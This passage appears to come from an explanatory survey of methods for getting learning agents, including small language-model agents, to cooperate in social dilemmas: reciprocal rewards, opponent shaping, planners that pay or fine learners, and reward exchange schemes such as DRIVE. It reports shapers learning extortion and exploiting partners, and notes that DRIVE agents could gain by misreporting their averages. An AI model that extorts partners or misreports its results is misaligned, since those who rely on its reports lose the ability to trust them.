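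The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of the value it expected. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes the partner for a fixed number of rounds, resets the total and tries cooperating again.

Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a plain learner, using the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the examples here. An agent that used only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 per round, while the plain learner exploited it and earned 3.7. With switching, the pair earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two plain learners. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or learned its policies while playing.

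Punishment was less useful in a small version of Clean Up, where agents can also freeze each other for a few rounds. The switching agent and a plain learner earned 16 together, compared with 18 when the agent used only its cooperative policy and 14 for two plain learners. These differences may be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs. But punishment could plausibly work poorly here because a frozen partner cannot clean the river.

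This method changes how the agent values its actions rather than the rewards themselves, but it can likewise reduce the reward the agent earns for its owner. It also requires both agents to have the same actions and rank the outcomes alike, so that the agent can reasonably guess its partner's interests by imagining itself in the partner's place.

### Opponent shaping

A Reciprocator gets an immediate reward for responding to what its partner has done. In opponent shaping, an agent instead chooses its actions for their effect on how the other agent learns, without necessarily changing any rewards. The shaper maximises its own game reward over a long series of episodes while the partner keeps updating its strategy. It may accept a loss in one episode if this teaches the partner to act in ways that earn the shaper more reward in later ones.

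*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) turns this idea into a training rule. The partner is a plain learner that plays a batch of games in parallel, updates its policy and plays another batch. The shaper remembers earlier episodes, so it can see its partner's behaviour change, and it updates its own policy only after the whole series of batches.

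The rule credits each of the shaper's actions with two amounts:

- the reward that follows in the same game, divided by the number of parallel games;
- the average reward, across all the parallel games, in every later episode.

The second amount covers all the games because the partner learns from the whole batch. An action in one game can therefore change how the partner later plays in every game. Meulemans and colleagues show that earlier rules gave too much weight to the current episode, so the effect on the partner's learning counted for too little.

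Self-interested shaping does not always lead to fair cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers against plain learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shapers learned extortion. They cooperated just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, while keeping most of the benefit.

The payoffs in the running example show why extortion is attractive. Suppose an extortionist returns its partner's cooperation only half the time and always returns defection. At γ = 0.9, cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now but adds an expected 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35 from the next round, so the partner's best reply is to always cooperate. The partner then gets 1.5 per round, and the extortionist gets 3.5, more than the 3 it would get by playing tit-for-tat.

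When two agents trained this way met, they moved from extortion to cooperation. Each agent's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and neither could simply exploit the other. Shapers also learned to cooperate with each other when they trained in a group that included plain learners. Groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could observe a partner learning and so discover that its own play could change the partner's behaviour.

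In the mixed group, unconditional mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, even though every agent still learns from the game's own reward. The designer has changed whom the agents train against.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, reach a similar result with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agents are neural networks that base each action on the entire history of a 100-round game. They play half of their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen memory-one strategies. To do well against so many strategies, they learn to work out what the partner is doing and adapt during the game.

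This ability also made them vulnerable to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to take an unfair share. When two of these extortionists trained together, they moved toward cooperation. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or if they received information identifying their partners. Without that information, agents had to learn to adapt during the game, and other agents could shape this adaptation.

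### Shaping language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* combines opponent shaping with a changed reward. It pairs two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in games with 20 rounds per episode. One copy is a plain learner that updates after each episode. The other, the shaper, updates only after five episodes, and its prompt includes a count of how often each pair of actions has occurred so far.

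With the payoffs from the running prisoner's dilemma example and neither agent's reward changed, the shaper exploited its partner almost completely, averaging 3.96 per round to the partner's 0.10. Two plain learners playing each other got 1 each. The partner would have received at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not found its best reply. The shaper also learned to make its partner give way in Chicken.

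The researchers then raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left all other payoffs unchanged, including the partner's. All runs now reached mutual cooperation. The shaper averaged 5.88 and its partner 2.86, compared with 1 each in the baseline runs with two plain learners.

The shaper's score includes the bonus, so it overstates what the shaper earned in the original game. The two scores together imply that both agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds, which means the shaper earned about 3 under the original payoffs.

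The bonus would not be enough without opponent shaping. The partner still gains by defecting in any single round, so it also has to learn that its behaviour affects later rounds. The form of the bonus also matters, because giving the shaper the sum of both agents' payoffs shifted the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. With that reward, the shaper does better by cooperating even when its partner defects, so it has no reason to punish defection.

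Stag Hunt needed no bonus because mutual cooperation already earned the shaper the most. Both agents averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4, compared with 1.30 for two plain learners. The same training method thus produced cooperation or exploitation, depending on which earned the shaper more. All these results come from one small model that could answer only with a single symbol for each action.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained somewhat larger models, some of which could also negotiate in words. Ordinary reinforcement learning drove models from several families toward greedy play, even if they had cooperated more at the start.

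They then used Advantage Alignment, a method that changes the credit an agent receives for its actions during training. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would normally expect. The method adds a term to the agent's own advantage:

weight × partner's advantage × discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages

Like the reciprocal reward, this term multiplies a measure of how well the agent has recently done by the effect of the agent's action on its partner. It reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has done well, and actions that harm the partner when the agent has done badly.

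In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, the resulting agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators. Against constant defectors they lost only the first round. In ablation runs, agents averaged 2.96 per round with the extra term and 1 without it.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether a new learner could exploit these agents in a game where two players exchange messages and then divide coins. Each player holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new learner profited with tricks such as insisting that scissors beat rock. Against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, it found no way to profit like this and learned to cooperate.

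The method is not yet reliable. In the coin game, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and its agents took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators, averaging 44.9 against 37.1. All three attempts to transfer the method to another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages, though the finished agent does not.

### What the owner gives up

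The Reciprocator learns from payoffs that differ from those of the original game, so the two agents are no longer playing that game. Zhou and colleagues say their method leaves the structure of the environment unchanged, but this is true only for the partner, which receives the same payoff as before for each pair of actions. They accept that one could describe two Reciprocators as playing a cooperative game instead of a social dilemma.

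The owner of a shaped agent loses out whenever reciprocating earns less in the original game than some other strategy would. The prisoner's dilemma scores from Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of this loss. Each entry in the table is the reward of the owner's agent. M-FOS is an opponent-shaping method that learns from many practice runs against its partner.

| Owner's agent | Against a plain learner | Against a Reciprocator | Against M-FOS |
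|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | −1.98 | −1.06 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −0.98 | −1.01 |

If owners can choose only between a plain learner and a Reciprocator, an owner loses nothing by choosing the Reciprocator and gains a lot if the other agent is a plain learner. This is an advantage over a care weight large enough to make an agent always cooperate, which leaves the owners in another prisoner's dilemma.

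But M-FOS earns more than the Reciprocator against every kind of partner in the table. Its advantage is greatest against a plain learner, which earns −1.88. An owner who could run enough practice games would therefore choose M-FOS, and the partner would earn less as a result.

The language-model experiment gives a similar estimate. The bonus for mutual cooperation reduced the shaper's earnings in the original payoffs from 3.96 to about 3 per round, while its partner's rose from 0.10 to 2.86. The owner still earned much more than the 1 per round it would have received with a plain learner, but almost 1 less than with a shaper that exploited its partner.

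If both agents reciprocate, neither owner has to make this sacrifice. Meulemans and colleagues note that mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so neither owner could gain by changing only its own agent's strategy. If the partner has instead learned to cooperate unconditionally, an owner can remove the reward for reciprocating and let the agent defect. The owner then gains 1 per round until the partner adapts, but loses 2 per round if both agents then settle into mutual defection. An owner who cares mainly about the near future, or who expects the partner to stop learning, may find that worthwhile.

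## Payments from outside the game

An outside party can also change the agents' incentives by paying or fining them according to what they do, as a government does with subsidies and penalties. Each owner can then train an agent on the same rewards the owner receives. But somebody has to fund the payments or have the power to collect the fines, so the size and required duration of the payments matter.

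### A planner that looks one learning step ahead

Baumann and colleagues built a planner, a program that learns which payments and fines lead two other learners to the highest combined reward. The learners have no memory and play one of the three one-shot games introduced at the start for 4,000 episodes of one round each. Each learner has a single parameter θ that sets its probability of cooperating. It repeatedly adjusts θ slightly in the direction that raises its expected reward, including the planner's payments and fines.

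Standard reinforcement learning is a poor way to train the planner, because the planner's payments don't affect what the players earn from the game in the current round, only how the players change afterwards. The planner therefore predicts each player's next learning update and adjusts its payments to improve the result of that update.

Let Vᵢ be player i's expected reward from the game, Vᵢᵖ its expected payment from the planner, and V the players' combined reward from the game alone. Player i's next step is

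Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ),

where ηᵢ is its learning rate and ∇ᵢ measures how fast a quantity changes as θᵢ increases. If the steps are small, they change the combined reward by about the sum of Δθᵢ × ∇ᵢV over the players. The planner's own parameters θₚ affect this sum only through the payments, so the planner updates them by

Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ) × ∇ᵢV.

For each player, ∇ᵢV is how much the combined reward would rise if that player cooperated slightly more. The other factor, ∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ, is how much a change in the planner's parameters would strengthen that player's incentive to cooperate. If both are positive, the planner makes the change.

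In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the combined reward is 2 + 2p + 2q when the players cooperate with probabilities p and q. More cooperation by either player always raises this total, so the planner keeps increasing the reward for cooperating relative to defecting. Once it has added more than 1 to the difference, the learners start to cooperate more.

The planner could get the same result by paying each player an amount equal to its partner's reward, which is equivalent to a care weight of 1/2, but this would cost 6 per round once both cooperated. Baumann and colleagues limited each payment or fine to 3 and penalized the planner slightly for the amounts involved. A bonus for cooperating changes a learner's incentives as much as an equal fine for defecting, so the planner does better to use whichever applies less often. The learners cooperated only 25% of the time at first, so bonuses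 were cheaper. As cooperation became common, the planner switched to fining defection, and the amounts actually transferred fell toward zero.

### What happens when the payments stop

After training, Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another 4,000 episodes. The table shows how often both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
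|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, the only one of the three games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without payments. Learners that start at 25% cooperation are below that game's 50% threshold and drift toward defection. The planner moved them above the threshold, and the game's own rewards were then enough to keep them cooperating. Potential-based shaping needs no budget, but it could not have moved learners past the threshold in a one-shot game.

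In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a player can always gain by defecting on a cooperator, so cooperation broke down once the payments stopped. The 53.8% figure for Chicken probably reflects learners that were still returning to defection. Defecting on a cooperator gains only 0.5 in Chicken, compared with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so learners abandon cooperation more slowly. The runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

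The planner had less room to improve the outcome in Chicken than in the other two games, where it raised the learners' combined reward from about 2 to almost 6. In Chicken, the combined reward was already 5.44 without the planner, close to the 5.5 the learners get when one gives way to the other. The planner raised this to almost 6, but the payments and fines averaged 0.41 per round.

These results depend on the planner using the exact effects of its payments on the learners. When it estimated those effects from sampled play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though it stayed at 96.0% in Stag Hunt. The amounts transferred were also four to eleven times as large.

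### A planner that can only redistribute

Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other. With this planner, the learners both cooperated 91.4% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, 98.9% in Chicken and 69.2% in Stag Hunt.

Redistribution is useful when only one player cooperates. Suppose the planner takes t from the defector and gives it to the cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector then gets 4 − t and the cooperator gets t, so cooperating is better against either action once t exceeds 1. In Chicken, any t above 0.5 is enough, because players already prefer to cooperate with a defector.

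Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution works poorly in Stag Hunt because the planner can't make mutual defection less attractive to both players at once. But a transfer of more than 1 would make hunting the better choice against either action in this game too, so the payoffs don't rule out success. The obstacle may instead be the look-ahead rule. The combined reward in Stag Hunt is 2 + 4pq, so if one player rarely hunts, the planner gains almost nothing by getting the other to hunt. If the learners drift toward defection before the planner has found the right transfer, its incentive to intervene shrinks. The standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points fits this explanation, since ten runs would produce it if seven reached almost full cooperation and three reached almost none.

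### The price of a promise

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) work out the least that an outside planner could pay to get the behavior it wants if it knew the game and chose its payments perfectly. The planner can't change the rules, restrict the players' choices or fine anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what all the players do, and the players trust it to keep its promises. The only other assumption about the players is that they avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if another is at least as good whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case.

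To get both players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the planner could promise each of them 1 if both cooperate and 2 for cooperating alone. With these promises, the payoffs are as follows:

| Prisoner's dilemma with promises | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns as much as defecting, and against a defector it earns more, so defecting is dominated. Both players cooperate and the planner pays 2 per round. No other set of promises would cost less, because each player could get 4 by defecting on a cooperator, so the planner has to add at least 1 to each player's reward of 3. In general, the minimum price of an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone.

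This makes the price of mutual cooperation 1 in Chicken, where each player could gain 0.5 by defecting. That is more than the players gain in total, since their combined reward is 6 when both cooperate and 5.5 when only one gives way.

In Stag Hunt, the planner can get both players to hunt without paying anything, by promising 1.5 to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting is then better against a defector (1.5 versus 1) as well as against a hunter (3 versus 2), so both players hunt and neither collects the payment. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a planner can bring about an outcome without paying exactly when it is already an equilibrium. Like potential-based shaping, a promise that is never paid cannot sustain an outcome that the players would have reason to leave.

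A promise that costs the planner nothing can also determine which of two players takes the worse option. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two users choose between a fast and a slow service, and each service halves in value if both choose it. The planner promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast service and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user is now better off choosing the fast service and the second the slow one, so they choose different services and the planner pays nothing.

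If the planner can fine each defector 1.5, defecting earns 2.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against another defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. While nobody defects, the planner collects no fines and funds no payments. This is why the amounts in Baumann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma could fall toward zero, although payments alone would have cost at least 2 per round. But the planner needs the power to enforce fines and must keep threatening them for as long as it wants the players to cooperate.

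A promise to pay 1.5 to a player who hunts alone costs nothing if both hunters always cooperate, but players that explore sometimes defect by accident. If each hunter does so independently in 5% of rounds, one of them hunts alone in 9.5% of rounds, and the payments average about 0.14 per round.

### Steering learners that have no regret

Learning agents also take time to discover which actions the promises favour, and they may collect payments while they learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) work out how much a planner has to spend on such learners if it can pay them but not fine them.

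A learner's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy in every round, given what the others did and what the planner offered. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Many standard algorithms meet this definition, but a Q-learner that never stops exploring does not, because it keeps deliberately choosing actions that earn less reward.

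This measure of regret leaves out retaliation. Two players who cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma each have a regret of 1 per round, because defecting against the same sequence of actions would have earned 4 instead of 3. Unpaid no-regret learners therefore end up defecting almost all the time, even in a repeated game where Pavlov would be an equilibrium. To sustain cooperation, the planner would have to keep paying at least 2 per round. Zhang and colleagues instead consider targets that are already equilibria, such as mutual hunting in Stag Hunt.

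Even then, no fixed total budget is enough over a long enough horizon. Zhang and colleagues show this in a game where two players want to choose the same action, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose the players choose the worse equilibrium whenever it remains an equilibrium under the offered payments. To stop them, the planner must offer one of them enough to deviate. The players can then choose an outcome that costs the planner more than 1/2. With a budget of B, this can happen at most 2B times, after which the players return to the worse equilibrium for good. They still count as no-regret learners, because so few rounds hardly affect their average regret.

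This is a worst case. In Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt, temporary payments were enough because those learners changed their behaviour gradually and stayed where the planner had moved them. A planner that assumes only that its learners have no regret can't rely on them to behave this way.

The total budget therefore has to grow, but the average payment per round can still shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any equilibrium without randomising in a normal-form game, one in which everyone acts once and at the same time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the planner pays each player that chooses its target action

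- a small bonus b, and
- a further 1 if any other player has strayed from the target.

The second payment compensates a player whom the others let down, so the target action is never worse than the alternatives. The bonus makes that action better by at least b in every round.

A larger bonus b reduces straying but costs the planner more. Suppose the learners' average regret per round is at most ε. Each time a learner strays, it adds at least b to its regret, so it can stray in at most a share ε/b of rounds. Ignoring constants, the average payment is at most b + ε/b, which is lowest when b = √ε. For typical no-regret learners, ε shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), where T is the number of rounds, not the temptation payoff. The average payment and the amount of straying therefore both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so the planner needs 16 times as many rounds to halve them.

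The planner needs the bonus for equilibria in which a player could switch actions without losing anything. In the Stag Hunt used here, promising 1.5 to a lone hunter already makes hunting better by at least 0.5, so the planner can omit the bonus. By the same reasoning, the average payment then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of rounds is enough to halve it.

### When the planner sees only the actions played

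The planner can use this rule in a normal-form game even if it sees only the players' actions, because the payments depend on nothing else.

That is no longer true in games where players move in turn. A strategy in these games includes what a player would do in situations that may never arise. If the planner can see complete strategies, it can still steer the players at the rate T^(−1/4) with payments below a fixed limit per round. If it sees only the moves players make, Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit is enough for every game.

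Their example is a group hunt in which players choose one after another and the hunt ends as soon as someone drops out. To persuade a player to hunt when the others don't, the planner can compensate that player for being let down, but only when the player moves first and the next one drops out. This becomes rarer as the group grows, so the compensation has to be larger, and for any fixed limit on it there is a group too large to steer. The planner could pay players for hunting in more common situations, but it would then still be paying them after everyone had learned to hunt.

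If the limit is allowed to grow in proportion to T^(1/8), steering becomes possible again. The average payment then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

Zhang and colleagues describe a game in which no planner can steer players to an equilibrium where they randomise by using payments that shrink to zero on average. A planner that also gives players private advice about what to do can steer them to such an equilibrium, and even to outcomes they could not reach by randomising separately.

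In Chicken, for example, suppose the planner tells both players to cooperate in half of all rounds, and in the other half tells one player, chosen at random, to defect and the other to cooperate. A player told to defect knows its partner will cooperate, so defecting is best. A player told to cooperate knows there is a 2/3 chance that its partner was told the same, which makes cooperating and defecting equally good. Neither can gain by ignoring the advice, and each averages 2.875 per round, compared with 2.67 when they randomise separately and 3 when they always cooperate. So with advice and an average payment that shrinks towards zero, the planner can get mutual cooperation in up to half of all rounds, whereas constant mutual cooperation would cost it 1 per round.

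### Steering agents when something is unknown

Not all learners have vanishing regret, and a planner may be able to spend less if it knows how its agents learn. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and the rewards on offer. Baumann and colleagues' learners also learn this way. The planner knows the game and a set of candidate learning rules, but not which rule the agents use. It can simulate every candidate in advance but gets only one attempt with the real agents.

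Huang and colleagues tested this in a Stag Hunt where each player gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if neither does. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the other player gets 4. The agents learned either slowly or quickly, and each of three planners had 500 steps to get them hunting. One planner assumed slow learners, another assumed fast ones, and the third started out uncertain and updated its beliefs from their responses.

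| Planner | Slow learners: success rate | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success rate | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Expects fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Expecting fast learners was a serious mistake when they were slow, because the payments were too small. Updating beliefs saved money with fast learners but was less reliable with slow ones. If both kinds are equally likely, the planner that updates its beliefs spends about 12% less on average than the one that assumes slow learners, but it succeeds 93% of the time, while the other almost always succeeds. If success matters more than spending, it might be better to assume that learners are slow.

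With many candidate learning rules, tracking beliefs about all of them becomes impractical. Huang and colleagues instead use the first steps to make payments chosen to reveal the learning rule, then steer as if the most likely candidate were correct. They tested this with ten agents, some of which learned more slowly when payments were high and so could collect them for longer. With carefully chosen payments, the method picked out the right combination of agents from 59,049 possibilities almost every time after 30 steps, compared with more than 300 steps for random payments.

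Huang and colleagues judge success by the agents' strategies at the end of the run, so the target doesn't have to be an equilibrium. For one common learning rule, they prove that a planner with enough steps and large enough payments can bring agents as close as it likes to any target. The agents may not stay there once the payments stop. In Baumann and colleagues' experiments, prisoner's dilemma players stopped cooperating after the planner was switched off.

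Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, study a planner that does not know the game's rewards or how actions lead from one state to the next. The setting is a mean-field game, which has so many agents that each one's reward depends on how the population as a whole behaves. The planner has to pay agents to explore so that it can learn about the game, and it changes its target as it learns.

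The agents therefore have to keep adapting. Widmer and colleagues assume that regret stays low over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run, so an agent cannot offset a long period of bad play with earlier good play. The average shortfall from the best outcome then shrinks to zero, as does the planner's average overspending relative to a planner that knows the game and pays just enough to make the target an equilibrium. If the target is not an equilibrium without payments, however, the planner must keep paying that minimum in every round.

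### Agents that pay each other

Agents can also reward each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a second component that sets how much to reward the others for their actions. An agent learns how to act from its total reward, including what the others give it. It learns how much to give from the effect on its own reward in the game.

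A game called Escape Room illustrates the need for payments between agents. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1 for doing so. Neither agent has a selfish reason to pull the lever, though either would gain by paying the other to pull it.

Adding a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner does not reliably solve the problem. The recipient usually has to learn from payments over several episodes before it changes its behaviour, while the payer's algorithm looks for benefits within the current episode and sees only a payment with no return. Yang and colleagues therefore train the paying component in a different order:

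1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its behaviour using the rewards and payments it received.
3. The agents play again with their updated behaviour.
4. Each agent works out how its earlier payments affected its game reward in the second episode, by way of the others' updates, and adjusts what it pays. It also counts a cost for the payments it made.

Yang and colleagues' method resembles Baumann and colleagues' planner, except that each agent learns to increase its own reward instead of the total, and it waits for the others to learn instead of predicting their next learning step. The agents consistently found the best outcome in Escape Room. In Clean Up, one agent specialised in cleaning the river while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner.

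Yang and colleagues also prove that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the proof leaves out the cost of paying. Including the cost need not remove the incentive to pay. In the version used here, each player earns 3 more when its partner cooperates, and a partner without memory will cooperate for any payment above 1. Suppose two owners decide whether their agents will pay 1.1 for each act of cooperation. After the agents have adapted, the owners receive these amounts:

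| | Other owner pays | Other owner does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | 3, 3 | 2.9, 1.1 |
| **Do not pay** | 1.1, 2.9 | 1, 1 |

Each owner does better by paying, whatever the other owner does, whereas each would have refused a care weight. But if only one owner pays, the paying agent defects while the other cooperates for barely more than it would get from mutual defection. The same thing happened when Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with a plain learner.

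### Payments that keep up with the game

A payment of 1.1 works only because defecting gains 1. If every payoff in the game doubled, defecting would gain 2 and the payment would be too small, although the dilemma would be the same. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) argue that payoffs often change in practice as prices move, sensors wear out or designers revise the task. They add that learned payments have the same weakness, because they have an upper limit and don't automatically grow with the rewards.

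The DRIVE method has agents exchange differences between rewards instead of fixed amounts. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported one. The program adds this difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's.

Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma keeps defecting on a cooperator. The defector reports 4, and the cooperator, whose average has fallen to 0, replies with −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4.

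| Prisoner's dilemma with DRIVE | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whichever action the other player takes. The payoffs are the same as if a planner had taken 4 from the lone defector and given it to the cooperator, but no planner is involved. Multiplying all the game's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves cooperation the better choice.

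However, the full swap takes time. After a long period of cooperation, the victim's average is still close to 3 when its partner first defects, so it replies with about −1 and the defector keeps about 3. The first defection earns nearly the same as cooperating, and only repeated defection brings a clear loss.

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with several other methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in an apple-picking game with twelve agents. When the rewards stayed the same, MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, did about as well as DRIVE in the three larger games. The researchers then made the rewards rise steadily, shrink toward zero, jump to at least ten times their original size, or swing up and down. The first three changes had little effect on DRIVE. When the rewards swung up and down, cooperation dipped whenever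 they came close to zero, then recovered. MATE held up only when rewards rose steadily in the apple-picking game, and Yang and colleagues' method held up only in Coins with four agents.

DRIVE relies on agents telling the truth, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Two cooperating agents should each reply with a difference of 0. But an agent that claims an average of 2 when its true average is 3 replies with −1, which raises its own reward to 4 and lowers its partner's to 2. If the differences were real payments between owners, each owner would have a reason to build an agent that understates its average.
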